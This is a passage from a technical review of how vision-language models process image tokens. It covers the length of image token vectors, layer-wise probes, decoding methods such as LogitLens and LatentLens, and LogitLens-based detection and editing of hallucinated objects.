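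The attention measurements are hard to reconcile with either group's explanation. Li and colleagues' theory predicts that long image tokens make attention diffuse, and in their selected heat maps, attention narrows to the relevant part of the image after the tokens are shortened. Qi and colleagues measured the entropy of attention over the image tokens, which is higher when attention is more spread out. Rescaling raised it from about 0.8 to 0.9 on all three of their test sets, and adding the earlier layers lowered it to 0.72. They describe the rise as the model searching more widely for positional information and the fall as confident selection. Accuracy improved in both cases, so the concentration of attention doesn't explain the improvement. The two groups used different encoders and language models, which may explain some of the conflict between their results.

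### Prefixes 36 times as long as text

In *The Gate Always Closes*, Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B extra information about how the regions of an image relate to each other. Their system calculated these relations from boxes around parts of the image and condensed them into four extra vectors, called prefix tokens, which it placed after the image tokens. The prefix tokens were much longer than the text vectors, with a length of about 24.6 compared with 0.68, and the model's answers got worse.

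They agree with Li and colleagues that Pre-Norm prevents long vectors from producing oversized attention scores, but they attribute the problem to the running sum. Each block adds only a limited amount to this sum, so a prefix token's vector that starts out very long still points mostly in its original direction in the last layer. Any position that attends to that token keeps receiving its original content, which skews the probabilities of the next word.

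To test the role of length, they rescaled the prefix tokens to the length of text tokens and compared the two kinds of prefix at several strengths, using 2,000 questions from GQA. A scale of 1 is the strength used in training, and a negative scale reverses the vector's direction. Each length in the table is the full length multiplied by the scale.

| Scale | Length of raw prefix | Accuracy with raw prefix | Length of matched prefix | Accuracy with matched prefix |
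|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.0% | 0 | 60.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 59.0% | 0.07 | 60.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 58.9% | 0.2 | 61.5% |
| 1 | 24.6 | 50.4% | 0.68 | 48.5% |
| −1 | 24.6 | 31.4% | 0.68 | 61.2% |

At full strength, the raw prefix lowered accuracy by 8.6 points and the matched prefix lowered it by 12.3, so matching the vector length to text didn't remove the harm. The matched prefix did more harm in this comparison, although Farazi and colleagues describe its effect as milder. Their description fits better when the model has no region boxes and the raw prefix has the same content for every image. In that setting, the raw prefix reduced accuracy to 34.7%.

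Vectors can be longer than text tokens without causing harm. At a scale of 0.3, the raw prefix was still 11 times as long as a text token but had almost no effect. Reversing the matched prefix removed the harm without changing the prefix's length, while reversing the raw prefix made the harm worse. LLaVA-1.5's ordinary image tokens are longer on average than these prefix tokens, and the model works with 576 of them because it was trained to. A long vector's content and whether training prepared the model for it seem to matter at least as much as its length relative to text.

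The running sum probably plays a part. Within a single trained model, the first block receives nearly the same rescaled vector whether the raw prefix has a scale of 0.3 or 1. The 8.5-point difference between those settings must then come from how the prefix changes in later layers, which depends on its starting length.

The effect of a prefix also varies with the task. The matched prefix at full strength lowered POPE accuracy by less than one point. On SugarCrepe, where the model must give a correct caption a higher probability than a slightly altered one, the raw prefix raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.9%, and the matched prefix raised it from 75.8% to 85.2%. Farazi and colleagues suggest that any general skew in word probabilities affects both captions equally and mostly cancels out, which does not happen in a free answer.

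In several versions, the system multiplied the prefix by a learned number, called a gate, which training could set to zero if the prefix didn't help. The gate ended at or near zero in every such version, including all 15 runs on Qwen2-VL-7B and all three on InternVL3-8B. Attention was a poor guide to whether the model used the prefix. In one LLaVA version with matched prefixes, the four prefix positions drew about 40 times as much attention as expected by chance, and nearly as much when they contained only zeros. With their content at full strength, they drew only about twice the chance level. Most of the LLaVA results come from single training runs, but scores on GQA's relational questions varied by only about 0.2 points between repeated runs.

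### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The lag that Li and colleagues describe and the dominance of the running sum that Farazi and colleagues describe both occur because a long vector keeps its direction when updates are added to it. In a Pre-Norm model, a token affects other positions only through its key, which determines how much attention it gets, and its value, which is the content they receive. The model calculates both from the rescaled hidden state, so the length of the token's vector can affect the answer only through the vector's direction in later layers. Li and colleagues argue that the harm comes from keys that fail to match the text's queries, while Farazi and colleagues attribute it to skewed content, which would be in the values.

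Researchers could test this with the raw prefix, which does little harm at a scale of 0.3 but lowers the same model's accuracy at a scale of 1. They could run the model at both scales and save the prefix's keys and values in every layer, then rerun it at a scale of 1, once with the saved keys from the 0.3 run and once with the saved values. The harm comes through misdirected attention if the keys restore accuracy, and from the content if the values do. None of these studies ran this experiment.

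If Qi and colleagues are right that shorter image tokens let the language model use position, shuffling the tokens should hurt the rescaled model more than it hurts the original. This prediction is easier to check, but they ran the shuffling test only on the original LLaVA-1.5.

To explain the improvements from retraining, researchers need to compare models that differ only in the length of their image tokens. They could train two models with a LayerNorm after the projector, fixing its gains so that image tokens have length 1 in one model and length 40 in the other, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Training a second pair with the language model frozen would show whether the improvements depend on changes to its weights. If shortening the image tokens helps only when those weights can change, its main benefit may be protecting the language model from damage during image training,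 as the MMLU result suggests.

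## What trained probes find in each layer

The length of a hidden state affects how quickly it changes direction, but researchers can't tell from the length what the state encodes. To find out, they train classifiers on the hidden states of a frozen model and compare the classifiers' accuracy layer by layer. They can use these probes to locate the layers of the image encoder and the language model where a property is easiest to read.

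### Fitting and checking a probe

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained probes to recognise dog breeds from the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their experiment followed the usual procedure:

1. Choose a property with known labels. Yu and Lee used ImageNet photographs of dogs, labelled by breed.
2. Run the frozen model on every picture and save one vector per layer. They always asked "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." and saved the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, which can draw on both the image and the question.
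3. Train a linear classifier on the vectors from one layer.
4. Test the classifier on pictures that it did not see in training.
5. Repeat for the other layers. This gave 32 probes, one per layer.

The probe for layer l turns the hidden state h into a probability for each breed:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W^{(l)} h^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big)$$

W has one row of 4,096 weights per breed, and b has one number per breed. Training adjusts only W and b. The question was the same for every picture, so its wording contained no information about the breed.

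Testing on new pictures is essential because a linear classifier with this many weights can memorise its training data. It can fit any yes-or-no labelling, even a random one, of almost any set of 4,097 vectors with 4,096 entries each.

Even high accuracy on new pictures can be misleading, so researchers sometimes add a control task. Suppose a probe for "animal or not" reaches 95%. For the control, researchers flip a coin once for each kind of object and give every picture of that kind the same label, so all beagles might be "heads" and all teapots "tails". If a probe predicts these meaningless labels with 90% accuracy on new pictures, the vectors identify the kinds of object and the probe has memorised which label goes with each kind. The animal probe could be doing the same. Its lead over the control, called its selectivity, is only 5 points, which is weak evidence that the model represents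 "animal" as a property of its own. Researchers can also usefully compare the probe with one trained on the same network with random weights, or with one trained on pictures with the object cut out, since the background, such as a lawn, may be enough to predict a dog. Yu and Lee report no control task.

A probe that passes these checks still doesn't show that the model uses the property. In Yu and Lee's experiment, the model only had to determine whether the picture showed an animal. That answer doesn't depend on the animal's breed, yet the probes could read the breed from the position just before the answer.

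### The best layer of an image encoder

The last layer of an image encoder is often a poor source of detail about a picture. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a dual encoder from Meta whose largest image encoder has 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters. They froze it and tested, one layer at a time, how well its features supported different tasks. For most tasks they trained something on top of the features, such as a network that draws boxes around objects or a projector leading into a language model. For tracking an object through a video, they trained nothing and matched patches by the similarity of their features.

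Tracking worked best near layer 32, object detection and depth estimation near layer 40, and answering questions about pictures at layer 47. Features from these layers came close to those of specialised encoders, including DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions. Performance usually fell sharply towards the end of the network.

Bolya and colleagues found a likely reason in the attention patterns. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mostly to its surroundings. From layer 33, every patch also attends to a few background patches, which seem to collect information about the whole image. This suits the contrastive loss, which uses only one vector per image, but it makes neighbouring patches harder to tell apart. Tracking by raw similarity gets worse immediately, while a trained detection network can use the collected information, so its best layer comes later. The best layer therefore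 depends on both the encoder and the method that reads its features.

Bolya and colleagues also compared three layers as the source of image tokens for a VLM, this time training the encoder along with the projector. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, and the captioning score can exceed 100.

| Layer connected to the projector | All tasks | Text, charts and documents | Captioning | Questions about images | Questions about video |
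|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 76.9 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 78.1 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 75.9 | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

Nearly all of layer 47's advantage over the last layer comes from images that contain text. For captioning, the last layer was slightly better.

Further training can change which layer has the most useful features. Bolya and colleagues dropped the encoder's last three layers and trained it further with a language model attached. Afterwards, the last remaining layer was best in every category they tested, including locating the object that a phrase describes, although the additional training data contained no examples of that task.

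Measuring only the last layer can also hide progress. When Bolya and colleagues improved CLIP's training recipe in a smaller model, the best layer's detection score rose by almost 10 points, while the last layer's score soon stopped improving.

### Readable in the encoder, missing from the answer

A VLM can fail at a task even when its image encoder contains the information it needs. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave the same visual tasks to four image encoders and to VLMs that combined each encoder with Vicuna.

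Three of the tasks involve matching a reference point marked in one image to one of four points, labelled A to D, in a second. To test the encoder, the researchers compared its vector for the reference patch with its vectors for the four candidates and picked the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. The VLM had to look at the marked images and answer with a letter. For the depth task, where the question is which of two objects is closer, they trained a small network to turn the encoder's features into a depth map. They also tested each VLM "blind", by giving it a blank image. The table gives accuracy for DINOv2, the best of the four encoders on every task except art style.

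| Task | Guessing | Encoder readout | VLM | VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on two objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match the same point in two views | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Which object is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Which picture has the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
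| Which picture shows a different 3D object | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On the matching tasks, the VLM did worse than guessing. This suggests a problem with how it chooses answers, such as a bias toward letters that are rarely right, as well as a problem with its vision. Its letter choices were very similar with and without the image.

To find where the information gets lost, Fu and colleagues repeated the encoder tests on the image tokens after the projector and after each layer of the language model. Accuracy on the four tasks they tested this way mostly stayed steady until the last layer, where it fell sharply in some cases. The image tokens therefore still contained the information.

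The comparison favours the encoder, because the researchers told the readout which patches to compare and how. The VLM had to find the marks, connect them to the letters and work out what the question meant. Fu and colleagues learned up to ten extra prompt vectors for the VLM from 1,000 examples of each task, but accuracy barely improved. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, and it increased attention to the marked points. Since the encoder and projector didn't change when the language model was tuned, their output must have contained information that the language model could learn to use.

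Fu and colleagues write that the language model in these VLMs stayed frozen during projector training, so it was never trained on image tokens. This could exaggerate the gap, but they saw similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained all the parts together.

The gap on some tasks may come more from training than from the architecture. *DepthLM* fine-tuned VLMs to estimate distances with accuracy comparable to that of pure vision models, without changing the architecture or the loss. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that VLMs do much better on things that have names, even when probes find enough information to do the task on nameless ones. Teaching the models invented names for unfamiliar shapes removed much of this difference, which suggests that the models match labels even when they could compare the shapes directly.

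The language model is a bottleneck for some visual tasks, but it can also improve the visual information it receives. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) probed the value vectors of image tokens, which hold the content that attention passes on. The best of these vectors were better for matching points between images than the vectors that had entered the language model, although some of the visual information inside the model made perception worse. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues found that the language model could largely make up for weaker image features in three VLMs built on CLIP.

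### Changing the prompt to separate the stages

Yu and Lee used their dog-breed probes to work out what different layers of the language model do. They kept each probe as it was after training on the original question, then tested it on hidden states from altered questions about new pictures. They made three kinds of change:

- New wording with the same meaning, such as "picture" for "image" or "feature" for "show".
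- A new object, such as "plane" for "animal", which changes the right answer from yes to no.
- A new answer format, with 1 or 0 in place of yes or no.

They kept only pictures for which the model gave the expected answer to both versions of the question. If changing part of the prompt lowered a probe's accuracy, they took this as a sign that the layer was sensitive to that part. On this basis they divided the layers into four stages.

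| Yu and Lee's name for the stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) | Effect on the breed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 | New wording has little effect |
| Lexical integration | 5–11 | 2–10 | Even small changes of wording lower accuracy |
| Semantic reasoning | 12–15 | 10–20 | Accuracy rises again for the 1-or-0 version |
| Answer formatting | 16–32 | 21–28 | New wording has little effect, but a different answer lowers accuracy |

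The boundaries are approximate. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, which is in the reasoning stage in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and Lee extend lexical integration to layer 13.

A bigger problem is that a fixed probe can fail even when the information it was trained to detect is intact. Suppose a probe separates two breeds with a score that averages +1 for beagles and −1 for boxers. If the new wording adds 1.5 to every score, boxers average +0.5 and the probe misclassifies most of them as beagles. The two breeds' scores are as far apart as before, and a probe trained on the new wording would separate them just as well. The drop in the middle layers therefore shows that the wording changes the last token's hidden state, but not that these layers combine the wording with the image. Training new probes on each altered question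 would show whether the breed became harder to read.

The early stage is similarly ambiguous. The last token belongs to the prompt template and is the same in every version. Its stability in layers 1 to 4 could mean that the changed word had not yet influenced this position, while other positions were already combining words and image. The evidence for the last stage is stronger. The probes fail there when the model is about to write "no" or "1" instead of "yes", as they would if the hidden state mostly represented the next word.

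The first two stages together take up 11 layers in LLaVA-1.5 and 10 in Qwen2-VL. After that, Qwen2-VL uses about ten layers for what Yu and Lee call reasoning, compared with four in LLaVA-1.5, and fewer for formatting the answer. They attribute the difference to the architecture of the language model. In support, they point to a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3, which has the same architecture as LLaVA-1.5's language model. The LLaVA-NeXT model showed nearly the same pattern as LLaVA-1.5, despite having more image tokens and different training data. But Qwen2-VL also has a different image encoder, and a comparison of three models can't rule that out as the cause.

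The timing of the stages could affect what a VLM can answer. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue that answering a factual question about a pictured person or thing takes two steps. The model must first form a representation of who or what is pictured, then recall facts about that person or thing. The later the first step finishes, the fewer layers remain for the second.

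### Splitting the information between image and question

A probe for one property can't show whether the model's answer depends on the image, the question or the combination. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure this with partial information decomposition. At each layer they represented the image by the average of its tokens, X_V, and the question by the average of its tokens, X_L. They then divided the information that the two contain about the answer Y into four parts:

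$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

R is the information in both vectors, U_V is the information only in the image vector, U_L is the information only in the question vector, and S (synergy) is the information available only from the two together.

For example, a picture might show a cup that is equally likely to be red or blue, with a question that is equally likely to be "Is the cup red?" or "Is the cup blue?". Yes and no are equally likely given only the picture or only the question, but the two together determine the answer, so there is 1 bit of synergy. If the question tokens have attended to the cup and encode the answer by a later layer, the question vector alone is enough to determine it. The same bit then counts as unique to language, even though it was computed from both the picture and the question.

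Wu and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using six kinds of question from GQA with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. The two models had very similar curves. The part unique to the image was largest at the start and shrank with depth, while the part unique to the question rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up roughly 82% of the total at the end. Wu and colleagues call this process modal transduction, meaning that visual evidence moves into the question tokens, where the model computes its answer. This is plausible, since Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) had already found in *What's in the Image?* that the hidden states of the question tokens store information about the whole image.

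But LLaVA's design makes some of this result almost inevitable. Its image tokens can't use the question, so the image vector in the cup example could not contain the answer at any layer. Any model that works out the answer in its question tokens would show language dominating at the end. Copying visual information into the question tokens should at first increase R, because both vectors then contain that information. The information becomes unique to language only if the image vector then loses it.

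The estimates themselves have more serious problems. The information in each vector separately gives two further equations:

$$I(X_V;Y) = R + U_V, \qquad I(X_L;Y) = R + U_L$$

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so Wu and colleagues add a rule that sets R to the smaller of I(X_V; Y) and I(X_L; Y). This rule forces either U_V or U_L to be zero, but in their results for LLaVA-1.5 both are above zero for five of the six kinds of question, so the reported numbers can't all come from the rule. For questions about an object's category, for example, they report 7.74 bits for R, 15.40 for U_L, 5.31 for U_V and 3.54 for S.

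The total for that row is 32 bits, which is far too much. A yes-or-no answer contains at most 1 bit, and 32 bits would be enough to pick out one of 4.3 billion equally likely answers. The main text describes Y as a discrete label, while the appendix describes it as the model's score for the right answer, which is continuous and could in principle carry more. Even so, their formula for two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ is

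$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

and it gives 20 bits only when ρ is about 0.9999999999995. Measurements on 900 examples can't support that kind of precision. The abstract also puts synergy below 2%, but the final-layer results for LLaVA-1.5 range from 2.5% to 11%. Averaging hundreds of image tokens before measuring anything could hide more of it, because a small object hardly affects the average.

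Wu and colleagues tested their account by blocking the question tokens' access to the image tokens in every layer of LLaVA-1.6. U_L rose by 7.7% for questions about spatial relations and never fell by more than 3.3%, although it should have fallen sharply if it consisted mainly of visual evidence arriving by this route. They interpret the increases as the model compensating less efficiently. A simpler explanation is that their U_L mostly measures something other than this evidence.

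The researchers advise caution about the absolute values and rely on the shapes of the curves. They used the same procedure at every layer but trained a separate estimator for each. The late rise appears in both models and for all six kinds of question, so it may reflect a real change, but inconsistencies in the estimates make this uncertain.

### Choosing a layer

These results favour trying several layers of an image encoder with the same kind of network that will eventually read the features. A layer chosen by raw similarity could be wrong for a VLM, as the difference between tracking and question answering in Perception Encoder shows. Some VLMs avoid the choice by combining layers. Qi and colleagues did this and also shortened the image tokens.

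The final test needs different pictures from the ones used to choose the layer. If 32 layers were all 70% accurate and each was measured on its own 500 pictures, chance alone would make the best one look about 4 points better than it is. Layers measured on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Probes help suggest which layers of the language model to intervene on, but they are less useful for making the final choice. Layers 12 to 15 are a reasonable place to start when intervening on how LLaVA-1.5 reaches a decision. The corresponding range in Qwen2-VL is 10 to 20, so layer numbers don't carry over between models. A probe can still read a property in layers where changing it no longer affects the answer, because the model has already used it. Steering each layer in turn measures the effect on the answer directly, and the results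 can differ from those of probes.

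## Reading image tokens as words

A trained probe can only test for a property that researchers chose in advance and have labels for. Decoding methods, which need no preselected property or labels, compare an image token with vectors that the language model uses for text and return the words whose vectors are most similar. These methods don't train on image tokens, so a fitting word can't come from a classifier that learned the task from labelled examples.

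### Three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues describe three decoding methods as versions of one procedure. Each method has a set of reference vectors r₁ to rₙ, and each vector comes with a word or phrase. To read the hidden state h of an image token, researchers follow three steps:

1. Calculate the similarity s_j = f(h, r_j) between the hidden state and every reference vector.
2. Pick the k reference vectors with the highest similarity, typically five.
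3. Return the words or phrases that belong to them.

The methods differ in where the reference vectors come from and how they measure similarity.

| Method | Reference vectors | Similarity f | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | The vocabulary's input vectors, before the first layer | Cosine | Words or fragments |
| LogitLens | The rows of the output matrix | Dot product | Words or fragments |
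| LatentLens | Hidden states of words inside whole captions, from eight layers | Cosine | Words, each with its caption |

LogitLens is the most widely used of the three. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it for text models in 2020. LogitLens multiplies a hidden state from an earlier layer by the output matrix W, which the model itself uses only after its last layer:

$$\text{scores}_l = W\,h_l$$

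This can work because each layer adds to a running sum, so hidden states from neighbouring layers are often similar.

The choice between the dot product and the cosine can change the result. Suppose h = (3, 4), the row for "tower" is (0.6, 0.8) and the row for "the" is (4, 3). The dot products are 5 and 24, so LogitLens returns "the". The cosines are 1 and 0.96, so a method based on cosine returns "tower".

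LogitLens also differs from the other two methods because it uses the output matrix, which scores possible next words. Krojer and colleagues tested an image of text in which one patch contained the word "couch". For that patch, LatentLens returned "couch" and LogitLens returned "potato", a plausible next word. Their training computes the loss only on the caption, so it doesn't teach the model to make sensible predictions at image token positions.

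In the last layers, common words can hide informative ones. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied LogitLens to image tokens in layers 26 to 28 of a VLM and often got commas, "a" or "in". After it removed a component that text vectors share, it got words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" with the same method. These are selected examples, but they suggest that some unreadable tokens still contain information about objects.

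Krojer and colleagues introduced LatentLens, which compares image tokens with words in context instead of vocabulary entries. They ran 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with descriptions of individual regions, through each language model. They saved the words' hidden states at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token at each layer. A word's hidden state depends on the words before it, so "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" has a different vector from "clocks" in a caption about a shop. LatentLens compares an image token from any layer with the saved vectors from all eight layers. Preparing the vectors takes about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes of storage per language model, and searching them takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

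### One patch through all three methods

Krojer and colleagues published 20 randomly chosen examples. One is a patch after layer 16 in a VLM that they built from CLIP's image encoder and the language model OLMo-7B. These are the top three results from each method:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | "him", "men", "Boys" |
| LogitLens | "minority", "mostly", "oya" |
| LatentLens | "man with balding head standing near cart"; a caption about four diners making a toast; "older man sitting on wooden bench" |

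EmbeddingLens and LatentLens both return words about men, while the LogitLens results make little sense. LatentLens adds details such as age and hair, but its captions describe other photographs, so the cart and bench they mention may not be in this one. In a check of 50 readable patches, the words before the matched word improved the description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

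EmbeddingLens can fail completely in other models. For one patch in a VLM built from CLIP and Qwen2, both EmbeddingLens and LogitLens returned fragments of programming code, while LatentLens returned phrases about a house, a building and a residence. LatentLens also fails sometimes. For another random patch, two of its top three matches were captions with a stray opening bracket.

### How many image tokens are readable

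Krojer and colleagues counted readable tokens in 15 VLMs, nine for which they had trained only the projector and six existing models. For each method, they took 100 patches per model at each of several layers and gave GPT-5 the top five words for each patch, along with the image and a red box around the patch and its neighbours. GPT-5 judged whether each word named something visible in the box, something conceptually related to it, or something elsewhere in the image. They counted a token as interpretable if at least one of its five words was related in any of these ways.

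They checked this judge against their own labels for 1,020 cases. GPT-5's judgments matched the human majority in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68. This implies about 51% agreement by chance alone, since (0.844 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) is about 0.68.

Averaged over all models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for LogitLens. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, LatentLens mostly scored between 60% and 85% at every layer. LogitLens stayed below 25% in the early layers of those models and reached 60% to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo versions. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, an earlier study of LLaVA-1.5, also found that image tokens become easier to interpret with LogitLens in later layers. EmbeddingLens results depended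 strongly on the language model, with 34% to 62% of tokens interpretable in OLMo but under 20% in Qwen2. The common belief that image tokens are meaningless when they enter the language model is therefore true of only some models.

Krojer and colleagues also tried to repair LogitLens with Tuned Lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer to bring that layer's predictions closer to the final layer's. The table shows the percentage of interpretable tokens for the four models they tested this way and the quality of each model's captions on a scale from 1 to 10.

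| Language model and image encoder | LogitLens | Tuned Lens | LatentLens | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| LLaMA3-8B + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

The correction helped in one model and hurt in three. It may have hurt because it was trained to match the final layer's predictions, and at image positions those predictions describe the patch poorly.

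Results varied much more among existing models. With LatentLens, 86% of tokens were interpretable in Molmo-7B-D, 78% in Molmo-72B, and 55% to 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, only 33% to 35% were. These two models are exceptions to Krojer and colleagues' claim that most tokens are interpretable in all the models they studied. Both are larger than the 7B models, but size alone doesn't explain their low scores, because Molmo-72B, the largest model in the set, scored much higher.

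The percentages also depend on how lenient the judge was. LatentLens still scored about 12% after only 100 steps of projector training, which roughly indicates how often the judge accepts nearly arbitrary words. Krojer and colleagues also trained a model only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. LatentLens scored about 38% on that model, but the matches were a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". A score of 68% therefore doesn't mean that 68% of tokens identify what is in the patch.

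The corpus-size test supports this reading. Krojer and colleagues drew random samples from the saved vectors and tested three models at four layers.

| Share of saved vectors | Interpretable tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

With a limit of 20 vectors per vocabulary token, a 1% sample has at most one vector for every five tokens at each layer. Most tokens then have no vector, yet the score falls by only about four points, because the judge often accepts a loosely related word. A precise description needs the larger collection, but the 1% sample is enough for a rough reading and takes up only 250 megabytes.

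### Image tokens enter the model resembling middle-layer text

LatentLens also shows which layer's text vectors an image token matches best. Image tokens entering the language model usually resemble text from the middle layers, rather than the first layers as would be expected. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the closest matches for incoming image tokens were text vectors from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the best matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the image tokens were taken from. All six existing models showed a similar jump, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. The matching layer is approximate because they saved no text vectors between layers 8 and 16.

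Their explanation is that the image encoder has already done work that a language model does in its early layers. A word enters the language model as a vector that is the same in every sentence, and the first layers add information about its context. An image patch has already been through about 24 layers of the image encoder, which combine it with information from the rest of the image.

This helps explain why a small projector is enough to connect the two models. For each patch, the projector can produce a vector that combines an object with its colour and surroundings, rather than having to find one vocabulary word. The language model already processes this kind of vector in its middle layers, and its early layers change the vector little. In the models with a frozen language model, image tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their starting vectors through the middle layers,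 while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Long vectors change direction slowly in a Pre-Norm network, and the image token vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as the text token vectors.

Image tokens change direction slowly across layers, which explains why their resemblance to middle-layer text vectors lasts, but not why it exists. Text vectors from some middle layers could also have a high cosine similarity with almost anything, which would produce the same matches. This is worth checking because the closest matches in Qwen2 always come from one layer. Krojer and colleagues looked for a few extreme coordinates that might dominate the similarities and found no systematic evidence of them. They did not insert image tokens directly at layer 8, which would test whether the model can process images without its early layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language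 model, image tokens matched text from layer 4 when they entered and changed direction much more across layers. Training the language model seems to make it rely less on image tokens that already resemble middle-layer text vectors.

Most of these experiments used a three-layer network as the projector, but replacing it with a single matrix changed the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.2 points. The two models' vector spaces must therefore have enough in common for a linear map to connect them. Training on one-sentence captions lowered the share by 2.5 points.

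Some researchers think this is true of vision and language models in general. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models trained separately on images and on text develop increasingly similar representations as they improve, because both kinds of data describe the same world. They tested it on 1,024 image-caption pairs. For each pair, they found the 10 nearest images according to an image model and the 10 nearest captions according to a language model, then measured how many pairs appeared in both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more candidate pairs. The overlap between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 13.5% with 1,024 candidates to 0.8% with 15 million. Two image models or two language models still overlapped by 35% to 62%. With lists lengthened to 1% of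 all candidates, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore match on broad categories but not on which of many similar items are closest.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the predicted rise in similarity with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge doesn't continue in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions were partly responsible. With detailed, human-written captions, the correlation between a language model's MMLU score and its similarity to an image model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions in the original test. But they kept the lists at 10 out of 1,024, so their result doesn't answer the objection about larger collections.

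A projector may need only this broad agreement because its training can supply the rest. Image tokens resemble text partly because of captioning training. The model trained to answer "top" or "bottom" had the same encoder and language model as Krojer and colleagues' captioning model, but its image tokens mostly did not resemble relevant words.

### Finding and removing invented objects with LogitLens

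Although LogitLens misses many image tokens, it can help detect hallucinated objects. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, a VLM with a different kind of connecting network. For an object o, they defined the model's internal confidence as

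$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,h_l(k_i)\big)_o$$

where h_l(k_i) is the hidden state of image token i after layer l. In LLaVA-1.5, this is the highest of 18,432 probabilities, from 576 image tokens in 32 layers. Real objects tended to have higher internal confidence than objects that weren't in the picture.

Jiang and colleagues then had both models caption 5,000 MSCOCO images and used the internal confidence c_o to separate real objects from hallucinated ones in the captions. Their baseline was the probability the model assigned to the object's name when writing the caption. Internal confidence improved mean average precision over this baseline by 22.45% for LLaVA-1.5 and 47.17% for InstructBLIP. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a real object scores higher than a hallucinated one, improved by 44.68% and 50.10%. These appear to be relative gains, as they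 are in the paper's segmentation results. If so, the baseline was weak, with an area of at most about 0.69 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.67 for InstructBLIP, where 0.5 is chance.

The same probabilities also show roughly where an object is. On ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, a map of LLaVA-1.5's internal confidence classified 76.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 67.3% for a map of the model's attention. An existing method that used only the CLIP encoder reached 75.6%, so the language model's layers added little to what the encoder provided.

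The editing method, called ProjectAway, takes a vector t for the object's name and subtracts a multiple of it from every image token k that has a positive dot product with t:

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

To get t, Jiang and colleagues ran the object's name through the language model and saved the hidden state of its last token. In LLaVA-1.5 they took t from layer 21 and edited the image tokens at layer 19. Setting α = 1 removes exactly the part of k that lies along t, but they used α = 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.5 for InstructBLIP because these values had the most effect without reducing the number of correctly mentioned objects.

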